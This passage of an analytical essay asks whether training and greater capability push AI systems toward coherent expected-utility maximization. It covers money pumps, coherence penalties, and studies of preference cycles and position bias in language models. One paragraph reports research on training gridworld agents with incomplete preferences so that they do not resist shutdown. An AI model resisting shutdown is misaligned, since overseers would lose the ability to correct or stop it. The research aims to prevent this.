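An AI system could improve in the same way. If training had left it with two conflicting aims, each dominant in different situations, greater capability would help it pursue whichever aim was active. Its score on a price list might rise while the aims still conflicted, because a price list mostly tests whether it can compare a sum of money with a gamble.

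### Can an agent reconcile its own aims?

The best reply is that a more able agent can also notice that its aims conflict and work to resolve the conflict. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one such process, which he calls value systematization. An agent comes to see its values as special cases of a simpler and broader value, much as a scientist explains several regularities with one law. Dan might realize that he wants both savings and evenings out because he wants a good life over the next ten years. He could then decide that saving €120 a month and spending €80 best serves that aim, and stop moving the money back and forth. He would have combined two u's into one, and ability helps with working out what his aims have in common.

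This means that ability and goals aren't as separate as the formula suggests. But an agent can notice a conflict without removing it, as Dan has. An agent may also resolve particular conflicts without ever forming a single ranking of everything. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DragonGod argues that intelligent systems have values that influence decisions in particular contexts, and wouldn't turn themselves into expected-utility maximizers. DragonGod asks readers whether they would take a pill that made them maximize one simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, because the pill would destroy much of what they care about.

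A commenter on the post takes a middle position, that agents will tend to resolve the explicit contradictions among things they currently care about but won't want to become maximizers in every respect, since that would go against their existing preferences. I find this the most plausible version of the reply. On this view, coherence will increase where conflicts are obvious and harmful, but how far the process goes remains open. Another commenter objects that such agents could still build separate machines that are strict maximizers. That is possible, but it wouldn't make the builders more coherent.

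All of this is argument, and DragonGod calls the post low-confidence speculation. The closest thing to a test of whether abler people more often reconcile their choices with an axiom is Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment on the independence axiom, which suggests the opposite. People with lower scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. In the online appendix to their paper, *When Choices Are Mistakes*, scores on the test also had no clear relation to endorsing the axiom.

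This is weak evidence against the reply, and Nielsen and Rehbeck call the result suggestive. Abler people may make fewer careless choices, so a larger share of their violations would be deliberate. People with lower scores may also be more willing to follow a rule shown on a screen, which would fit the finding that participants revised their choices just as often to match the opposite of the axiom. The slightly higher ability scores of the learners in Dohmen and Gerasimou's study slightly support the reply. But they may have been learning to read the lotteries, which would only have reduced their calculation errors.

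It is also hard to tell from a revised choice why the person revised it. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people their inconsistent choices and let them reconsider, to better measure the preferences that matter for their welfare. Someone who revises a choice may have discovered what they wanted all along, as Carla did, or may have decided for the first time how to weigh two things they wanted. Only the second involves reconciling aims. None of these experiments tested whether ability helps with that. Researchers would need people who already understand the arithmetic and have a known conflict like Dan's, and would have to see whether the abler ones were more likely to settle on one plan and still be following it months later.

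## Does training push machines towards coherence?

An AI system doesn't have to find and settle its own conflicts, because its developers can change it from outside. People differ in ability because of their genes, development and schooling. Evolution shaped those genes by selecting for reproduction, not obedience to axioms. A model's developers choose a training objective, a formula that scores what the model does. A program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to improve the score. The developers compare the finished models and keep the ones they like best.

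If training removes contradictions, machines could become coherent even if ability and consistency were unrelated in people. We can't use the human correlation to determine whether training does this, because the correlation comes from comparing different people, not from tracking how one mind changes as it is optimized.

### A money pump with three trades

The best-known argument for machine coherence uses no human data. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with taxi rides in his Arbital essay *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a ride to whichever city it prefers. Suppose it starts in Berkeley with $500. It pays $50 to reach San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley, where it now has $350. After three circuits it has $50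 left. A series of trades like this is called a money pump.

An agent that gives each city a fixed value v can't lose money this way. The most it will pay for a ride is the difference in value between the two cities, and around a full circle these differences cancel:

[v(SF) − v(Berkeley)] + [v(San Jose) − v(SF)] + [v(Berkeley) − v(San Jose)] = 0

Violating independence can also cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Two ten-sided dice decide the last two gambles, and neither gamble pays anything unless the first die shows a 9. The agent holds the 10% chance of $1 million and pays a cent to swap it for the 9% chance of $5 million. If the first die shows a 9, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another cent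 to swap back. If the first die shows anything else, the agent wins nothing with either gamble. In both cases it ends up with what its original gamble would have paid, minus the one or two cents it spent on swaps.

Yudkowsky concludes that sufficiently strong and general optimization should remove losses like these. He thinks perfect coherence would take too much computation, but he claims that people won't be able to predict any large contradiction in the behavior of a sufficiently optimized agent, because the agent could easily eliminate any contradiction simple enough for people to foresee. He also allows that developers might build a very capable agent without optimizing it that thoroughly, or that their methods might overlook some form of incoherence.

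The taxi example works only on a shortsighted agent. Suppose the agent knows that it will get these three offers and no others. In San Jose, it would pay for the last ride to Berkeley. In San Francisco, it is therefore choosing between staying there and ending up in Berkeley with $100 less, so it stays. It takes only the first ride and spends $50 to reach a city it prefers. However, philosophers have designed more elaborate series of trades that also trap agents who look ahead.

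### When training would remove the contradiction

Whether training breaks the taxi habit depends on what the objective scores. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher numerical reward. Suppose the reward is the money the agent has left at the end of each day. A circular trip then scores 150 lower than staying at home. The agent's behavior varies somewhat from day to day, and it scores higher on days with fewer wasted rides, so each adjustment makes circular trips rarer, whether or not the developers know about transitivity.

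Now suppose users rate each ride separately, and most of those who rate each route prefer its destination to its starting point. Every ride now earns a reward, so the same procedure teaches the agent to travel in circles. If training includes only one of the three routes, the agent never completes the circle, and the cost of doing so never affects the score. Any circular preference it picked up elsewhere can then survive.

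Evolution has much less information to work with. A gene that makes people more consistent spreads only if it leads to more descendants, and a few bad trades make little difference to how many children someone has. Evolution can even favor contradictions. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer of an animal choosing where to feed in winter, when it could starve or be killed by a predator. When its energy reserves are between 15 and 38 out of 40, the choices that best keep it alive form a cycle among three feeding places.

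Choosing between finished models is more like evolution than like training. A company that builds five models and keeps the one that programs best also keeps whatever contradictions that model has outside programming. Training can correct a contradiction directly, but only if it affects the score. Even then, the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar situations, so an agent that has learned to stop riding in circles might still trade shares in circles.

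### What the theorems leave open

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy the four axioms. It doesn't show that an agent that violates them will lose money, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues AI researchers often overlook. To get from the theorem to a prediction about machines, researchers need money-pump arguments, which rest on further assumptions about how an agent responds to a series of offers.

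Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a year in Rome and a year in Tokyo, and adding €100 to the Rome option doesn't change that. An indifferent agent would treat the €100 as a tiebreaker, so this agent isn't indifferent. Someone could get it to swap Rome plus €100 for Tokyo, and then Tokyo for Rome without the money. But the agent can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Under this rule it keeps Tokyo, never has to act against a preference, and still has incomplete preferences.

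In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness does work as a prediction about AI behavior, but he finds a gap in the argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. That is strange, but the cent buys a small reduction in risk, so the agent isn't accepting a guaranteed loss. An agent can therefore avoid guaranteed losses without obeying all four axioms.

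Developers can also create incomplete preferences on purpose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this to make agents that don't resist shutdown. They trained agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards, and rewarded them for having preferences only between episodes of the same length. For example, an agent might prefer three coins to two in a short episode, but have no preference between either of these and one coin in a long episode. Its preferences are incomplete because the third coin doesn't act as a tiebreaker. The trained agents scored close to the maximum both for usefulness and for not favoring any episode length. Gridworlds are very simple, but the experiment shows that training doesn't always push agents toward expected-utility maximization.

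Financial markets may be a much larger example. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an argument that a market of traders who each maximize utility can be impossible to exploit, even though the market as a whole doesn't maximize any utility function. The market's implied preferences are incomplete because they depend on the path of earlier trades.

Incomplete preferences can make an agent miss opportunities even when they don't lead to certain losses. Imagine an agent with two parts, each of which can veto a trade. It will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first is worth 3 to part one and −1 to part two, and the second is worth −1 to part one and 3 to part two. If each part vetoes whatever hurts it, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and they start to act like one agent that maximizes the sum of their gains.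 Training that rewards both parts' results could therefore favor more complete preferences even if no one tries to exploit the agent.

### How often does incoherence cost people anything?

If contradictions were usually expensive, people should often lose money through them. Arkes and colleagues searched 107 articles about money pumps and intransitive choice and found no demonstration of anyone being repeatedly exploited in this way.

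Arkes and colleagues also looked at preference reversals, in which someone chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose Eva chooses lottery A over lottery B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. She has $2, borrows $3 and buys B for $5. She then swaps B for A, which she prefers, and sells A for $3. After repaying the loan, she has lost her $2 and has no lottery. Of the 1,036 articles they found on this subject, only four tested whether people lost money through such reversals.

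In those four experiments, people usually learned quickly from their losses. In one, the share of choices that showed a reversal fell from 33 percent to about half that after three rounds of exploitation, and to below 5 percent after nine. In another, a group with no limit on the number of exploitative trades went from 55 reversals to one after three trades. Participants in Dohmen and Gerasimou's study became more consistent without any feedback, whereas the feedback in these experiments was a direct loss of money.

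These results suggest that ordinary life puts little pressure on people to be coherent, but that people can adapt quickly when a contradiction costs them money. This supports the idea that training can remove a machine's contradictions when they lower its score. But the pressure may work only on the specific contradiction being punished. Arkes and colleagues cite a market experiment in which nobody exploited people's contradictions for money. The usual preference reversal disappeared, but the opposite reversal became more common.

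Contradictions are not always harmful, either. Arkes and colleagues describe a study of more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after controlling for attitudes to risk. This is only one study, though, and Arkes and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none.

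Bales points out that many organizations succeed despite being exploitable in theory. Companies compete for money, yet their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Presumably nobody exploits these cycles often enough to matter, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Even a perfectly coherent machine can be exploited in other ways, since a fraudster can lie to it and a better-informed trader can profit from its ignorance.

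Coherence has drawbacks too. Effort spent removing contradictions from an AI system could instead go into teaching it about financial markets, which might protect it better. Checking every choice against every other also quickly becomes impractical. Bales also considers an AI system that has cyclic preferences and helps to train its successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, which its predecessor would consider a waste. Making the successor coherent therefore isn't clearly an improvement by the predecessor's preferences.

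### The pressure that remains

Even so, there is pressure toward coherence. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, describes three ways it could work: an agent may reform itself, the process that creates it may favor coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. The first is the most demanding. According to AI Impacts, the agent has to detect the problem, care about the losses, think them likely enough to be worth preventing, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences might not see the taxi fares as a loss, since it preferred the result of every ride.

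The second way requires much less of the agent. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership, a loss of $52 a year. The assistant might never notice, but the user can complain and the developer can retrain it.

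Another objection is that coherence may tell us nothing about behavior. An observer can find a utility function to fit any behavior, just as biologists can make an animal's choices look consistent by redefining what it values. In Bales's example, someone who pays to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might value a different food most at each moment.

Grace replies that the agent's internal workings are what matter. If the assistant really wants to save its user money, the $6 membership conflicts with that aim, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits the purchases. Removing the conflict would probably leave an agent with recognizable aims that it pursues less wastefully. For example, an agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably settle on about twelve, and would be unlikely to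 develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. Bales agrees that the argument becomes informative once we know something about an agent's goals, but this requires studying the goals as well as the axioms.

Given these objections, training tends to push machines towards approximate expected-utility maximization only where contradictions hurt performance, are common in training and are easy to fix. This pressure should be strongest for systems that manage money, face opponents who look for weaknesses, or carry out long tasks that developers score by the final result. Its overall strength is unknown. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent, but also that computers have mastered some skills far faster than evolution produced them.

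### A year of school fees in Malawi

The human evidence closest to training comes from a randomized experiment on schooling, which Kim, Choi and colleagues published in 2018. J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* summarizes it. In 2012, the researchers chose classrooms at random and offered the girls in them a year of school fees and small cash payments, worth about $70 per student, on the condition that they stayed in school. Four years later, the researchers tested how consistently the girls divided money between safer and riskier options, and between earlier and later payments. The main results cover 2,812 girls from 83 ninth- and tenth-grade classrooms.

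Among ninth graders, the offer raised consistency by 3.3 percentage points in the risk task and 3.1 points in the time task, both gains of about 4 percent over the comparison group. In the Dutch data, a difference of one standard deviation on the Cognitive Reflection Test was associated with a difference of about 2.5 points on the Afriat index. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differ, but the schooling effect doesn't look trivial.

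Ninth graders who received the offer were also 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass the national exam at the end of tenth grade. The offer hardly changed tenth graders' education, and the researchers found no effect on their consistency. Both grades received money, which suggests that schooling rather than the cash made the ninth graders more consistent. This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because the two grades may have differed in other ways.

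Changes in cognitive ability, personality and economic preferences together explained only about a third of the improvement in consistency. Some of the rest could reflect changes in ability that the tests missed. Still, education may make people more consistent without making them much more able.

Schools reward attendance and exam results, not choices that satisfy GARP, so the girls' consistency was probably a by-product of their schooling. Training a machine on useful tasks could likewise make it more consistent. But the extra schooling may have worked by teaching the girls to handle numbers and read instructions more carefully, so the experiment doesn't show that education resolves conflicts between a person's goals.

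### Training on the axioms themselves

Developers could also train models for coherence directly. In *Revealed Rationality* (August 2026), the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews proposes turning the axioms into penalties that a program can calculate from a model's own answers. The program checks only whether those answers fit together, so nobody needs to supply correct ones.

The simplest penalty is for inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. By its own estimates, €0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and €0.50 is a fair price for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets receives €1.10 and pays out €1 whether or not it rains. Andrews's penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stakes, here 0.10 / 2 = 0.05. It is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent.

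For preferences, the program can give the model a series of budgets and calculate 1 minus the Afriat index. The shopper who violated GARP with token prices of 1 and 2 scored 0.80 on the index, so the penalty would be 0.20. A third penalty tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function with ordinary caution about risk can explain how a model divides money between uncertain outcomes. This comes closer to testing expected-utility maximization. A developer could add any of these to the usual training objective:

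total loss = ordinary loss + w × penalty

Training lowers the total loss, and the weight w determines how much the model gives up elsewhere to become more consistent.

Andrews reports no training run with these penalties, but he cites evidence that related methods work. Betz and Richardson made language models' probabilities more coherent by training the models on their own output. Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for forecasting real events, and its forecasts became harder to exploit even though the reward didn't target consistency.

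The forecasting result may not extend to preferences. Probabilities that match how often things happen have to be consistent with each other, so training for accuracy also pushes toward coherence. No similar fact determines how much a model should value apples over pears, so greater accuracy won't produce a consistent ranking if the reward doesn't favor one.

Coherence also doesn't require accuracy. A model that always gives a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain has a penalty of zero, although its forecasts don't depend on the weather. A model could also learn to satisfy GARP by always buying equal numbers of both kinds of token. If developers used penalties like these, they could raise measured coherence without raising capability. A correlation between coherence and capability across AI systems would then partly reflect what developers chose to train for.

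A low penalty wouldn't show that a model had good goals either. Andrews emphasizes that a model can satisfy every axiom while pursuing terrible aims. The model might also be consistent only on the kinds of problems it was trained on, much as supermarket customers' consistency in an experiment didn't predict their consistency in the shop.

### Learning from people who disagree

Much of a language model's training pushes away from coherence. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text by many authors, who disagree with one another. Suppose the authors fall into three equal groups, whose rankings of the three cities conflict in the same way as the divided agent's three drives. Two-thirds of the authors prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, two-thirds prefer San Jose to San Francisco, and two-thirds prefer Berkeley to San Jose. If the text gives no clue about which group an author belongs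 to, the best prediction gives the majority's preference in each pair a probability of two-thirds. A model that always gives the more likely answer reproduces the taxi agent's cycle. A model that picks each answer at random in these proportions produces a cycle in (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3 of triples, compared with a quarter for coin flips.

The training objective penalizes the model for fixing this contradiction. The usual loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the author wrote. If two-thirds of authors write a given answer and the model gives that answer a probability of two-thirds, its loss is about 0.64 per question. If the model kept the same confidence but reversed its answer on one pair to make its ranking consistent, its loss on that pair would rise to about 0.87.

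Real text often contains clues about the author, so a model can learn to predict each group separately. It might then answer consistently while writing as a member of one group and contradict itself only when it switches to another. Andrews therefore recommends giving a model one fixed role for each set of test questions. But a fixed role doesn't guarantee consistency, and he cites a study by Wen in which assigning models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced their compliance with GARP.

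Later stages of training can narrow this range of characters by rewarding the answers developers want. But developers usually want several things at once, such as helpful answers, safe answers and low computing costs. The highest-scoring behavior makes consistent trade-offs between these aims if one formula weighs them the same way on every task, but when different tasks reward different trade-offs, the model can learn all of them.

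Suppose an assistant learns from programming tasks to use up to ten minutes of computing to save a user one minute, but learns from customer-service tasks to use no more than two. Moving ten minutes of computing from programming to customer service would then add about one minute to users' programming work but could save nearly five minutes in customer service. This waste would never show up if the assistant trained on each kind of task separately. Training on longer projects that combine both kinds of work under one computing budget would lower the assistant's score for the waste, giving it a reason to settle on a single trade-off.

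## Do more capable language models have more coherent preferences?

Training pushes language models towards consistency in some ways and away from it in others, so researchers have to test how coherent the models are. Since 2025, several groups have given models choices much like those in experiments on people. Some found that more capable models contradict themselves less, and others found no such pattern.

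### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". A model saw two descriptions, labeled A and B, and had to reply with the letter of the one it preferred. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options.

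The 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers therefore asked about some of them and fitted a utility function to the answers. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from moment to moment around an average μ(x), with a variance of σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot Φ(1) = 84 percent of the time. When numbers like these predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model behaves much like an agent with one noisy ranking.

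By this standard, larger models were more coherent. The fitted utilities predicted their choices better, and cycles became rarer as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility directly. They treated a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, as one more outcome and estimated its utility from the model's choices. Suppose the choices give $100 a utility of 2 and nothing a utility of −1. An expected-utility maximizer must value the lottery at 0.5, so if the model's choices put it at 0.2, the error is 0.3. Larger models had smaller average errors. The same pattern held when models had to judge the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the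 average utility of each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their probabilities. On questions like this, the error had a correlation of −0.68 with the MMLU score.

The rate of cycles can fall without a model resolving any contradictions. A model that is indifferent among three outcomes may answer at random and produce a cycle a quarter of the time, although indifference violates no axiom. Larger models were also more decisive, and decisiveness alone reduces cycles, as it did for the noisy agent with a single ranking.

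The answers also had no consequences, since the models didn't receive what they chose. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only somewhat more than 60 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices they had held back. But when they tried to use these preferences to motivate the models to work better, they found no reliable effect.

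### Models that had to do what they chose

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, picked one and answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora. In another experiment, the model chose between two professional assignments and started work on one. The researchers cut this work off after a paragraph or two to save money, but didn't tell the models beforehand.

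Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Scores ran from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 200 questions formed 20 groups of ten, and each model compared every pair within a group, making 900 choices with 2,400 triples that could form a cycle. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. With six other measures of capability, the correlation ranged from −0.64 to −0.82 for the questions and from −0.41 to −0.63 for the work assignments.

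The questions made cycles fairly easy to avoid because the models had strong likes and dislikes. Nearly all the models preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they write when given a free choice of topic, and avoided questions that asked for product recommendations or ethical judgments. A typical model chose a question from its favorite category over one from its least favorite about 97 percent of the time. An agent with such strong preferences will rarely form a cycle that includes questions from both categories, even if its choices among the rest are very inconsistent.

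### Position bias

Many models tend to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. This position bias can be very strong. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two work assignments that it would otherwise have picked equally often, the odds of it picking the first were 257 to 1.

Position bias creates cycles even in a model with a consistent ranking. The noisy agent that values three options at 2, 1 and 0 forms a cycle in 12.7 percent of triples at a precision of 1. Adding a bias that makes it pick the first of two equally good options 76 percent of the time raises that rate to 16.4 percent when the order is random. With a bias as strong as Llama's, the rate is 25 percent, the same as if the agent chose by coin flip.

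Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the models whose bias reached that 76 percent level. For the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 among the 14 remaining models. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so gives less weight to extreme ones, was −0.43 and could be due to chance (p = 0.13). For the work assignments, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was −0.25 (p = 0.42).

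Removing models can weaken a correlation by narrowing the range of capability. That probably isn't what happened with the work assignments, because the 13 remaining models varied in capability almost as much as the full set (a standard deviation of 14.2 points on the index, compared with 15.0). But the estimate is imprecise. With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.70 and 0.35.

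Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative. They argue that the preferences "are incoherent either way", whether cycles come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function. This is a good reason if the question is how models behave, because someone who controls the order of the options could turn a biased model into a money pump.

It is a weaker reason if the question is whether more capable models have more coherent goals. A model that stops favoring the first option may only have become better at comparing two long pieces of text. Its goals could conflict as much as before, or they could have been consistent all along. The results for all models are therefore a fair measure of consistent behavior. The filtered results are better evidence about the preferences behind that behavior, but they are inconclusive.

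Mazeika and colleagues think position bias expresses indifference, with models always answering "A" or always answering "B" because the instructions don't allow a tie. When they averaged the answers from both orders, so that "always A" counted as a 50–50 split, the fitted utilities predicted choices much better. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found position bias among nearly identical investment portfolios, where a chooser has little reason to prefer either one. But indifference can't explain a bias as strong as Llama's, which would override most preferences the model had.

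Reasoning before answering seems to reduce position bias. On Wang and colleagues' scale, a bias of 200 points means picking one position 76 percent of the time. Models that could reason averaged 94 points on the questions and 101 on the work assignments, while models that answered immediately averaged 230 and 417.

### Ladders of better and better outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function can be fitted to almost any fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle, because it also prefers the improved A to A.

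The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder from worst to best. One ladder might start with a poor-quality generator and end with an excellent one. Another model checked whether the order of the steps was clear, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. The researchers then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, with each statement in a pair coming first half the time.

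For each ladder and each of the 30 statements, this gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. If a model chooses the ladder's statement over the other one in 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent of trials as the steps improve, the curve passes. If the fifth figure is 48 instead of 65, the curve fails, because the model chose the fifth step less often than the fourth.

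When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they put them in the right order 97.3 percent of the time. But an average of only 59.5 percent of the curves never reversed, across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table gives this percentage for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
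|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Among the GPT-5.4 models, the middle-sized one scored highest both with and without reasoning, so coherence didn't simply rise with size. Reasoning raised these models' scores by 17 to 33 points, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. But reasoning made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM-4.5 scored lower with it. Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model in Wang and colleagues' experiments, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning.

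Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain why Mini beat Standard. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and the small model might not reproduce some of the larger model's contradictions. This is a conjecture, and nobody has compared otherwise identical models trained with and without distillation on this test.

The score can also overstate coherence. A curve that stays at 0 or 100 percent never reverses, so a model passes whenever the unrelated statement is so good or so bad that no step on the ladder could change the model's choice. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its win rates were unusually flat. Only 58 percent of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend, compared with 86 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had the lowest score of the six. Some of Opus's lead may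 therefore come from stronger preferences about the unrelated statements.

### Would noise spread the failures evenly?

Models failed more often on some subjects than on others. With reasoning, 89 percent of curves about life and species never reversed, compared with 43 percent of those about religion and 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would have spread the failures evenly across subjects. They suspect that models contradict themselves on religion and freedom because the people who wrote the training text disagree about these subjects.

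The argument doesn't work, because noise causes more errors when options are close in value. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking and chooses by the logistic rule at a precision of 1. Two neighboring steps of a ladder on one subject have values of −1 and 1, and an unrelated statement has a value of 0. The model will choose the lower step over the statement 27 percent of the time and the higher step over it 73 percent. If each step is compared with the statement in 20 independent trials, the higher step will win less often than the lower one only about three times in 10,000.

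On another subject, the neighboring steps have values of −0.1 and 0.1. The win rates are 47.5 and 52.5 percent, and the higher step will win less often than the lower one about 32 percent of the time. The noise is the same on both subjects, and neither involves a conflict between rankings. Models could therefore fail more often on religion just because they assign less value to one step of religious freedom, say, than to one step of species survival.

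The high accuracy in direct comparisons doesn't rule this out. Two steps of a ladder describe the same situation and differ in one respect, so a model can easily tell which is better even if the difference is tiny. Weighing each step against an unrelated statement about the economy is much harder.

Ajayi and colleagues also point out that models usually gave the same answer every time, but this doesn't rule out noise, because they ran the models at a temperature of 0, a setting at which a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that leans towards A by 51 to 49 will then choose A nearly every time. If small changes in wording shift this lean at random, the model will seem decisive at every step and its curve will still reverse.

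The differences between topics also rest on very few ladders. After the checks, one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom, and four about life and species remained. To separate noise from conflict, researchers could measure the gap in value a model places between neighboring steps and check whether its preferences still reverse when the gaps are large.

### Several rankings in one model

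Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) look for conflict more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare every pair of 50 items many times, with varied wording. The items were jokes, people a runaway car might hit, US cities (by population) and radioactive isotopes (by half-life).

If a model has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every item, its choices follow a strict rule. For instance, if it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

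A single ranking with noise can violate the strict condition if some items are noisier than others, so Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no such ranking can explain the choices is too strong. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.1, with standard deviations of 0.5 for A and B and 5 for C. By Mazeika and colleagues' formula, the model chooses A over B 92 percent of the time and B over C 51 percent of the time, but A over C only 59 percent of the time, which violates the condition. A clear cycle in the model's usual choices, like the one with the athlete, is better evidence of conflict.

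The researchers then fitted a model that lets each choice come from one of up to five rankings. In most cases, it predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The number of rankings depended heavily on the subject. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking for dilemmas about whom to sacrifice but about three for jokes. The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B had about two for the dilemmas and one for the jokes, so greater capability did not always mean fewer rankings.

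A model that gives several different rankings doesn't always have several aims, either. When ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 3rd in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Population has nothing to do with values, so this must be a calculation error. Some disagreements about jokes and dilemmas could be errors too.

Researchers disagree about how common such mixtures are. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of choices between moral principles. No model was transitive in all 12, although 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set fitted a single order. Models followed that order decisively in only eight of the 60, choosing the same side of every pair at least 90 percent of the time. Only GPT-5.2 did well on this stricter test. The paper found little evidence that the models switched between several rankings.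 Its materials and models differ from Chawla and colleagues', so both results could be right.

### Decisions with probabilities

Most of these tests involve outcomes that are certain, so they don't show whether a model combines values and probabilities as an expected-utility maximizer would. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical decisions. A model read about a patient and diagnosed a disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In a separate session, it estimated the probability p that the patient had the disease.

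A decision-maker who minimizes expected cost compares three numbers:

- diagnosing the disease costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out costs p × the cost of a missed case
- deferring costs a fixed amount

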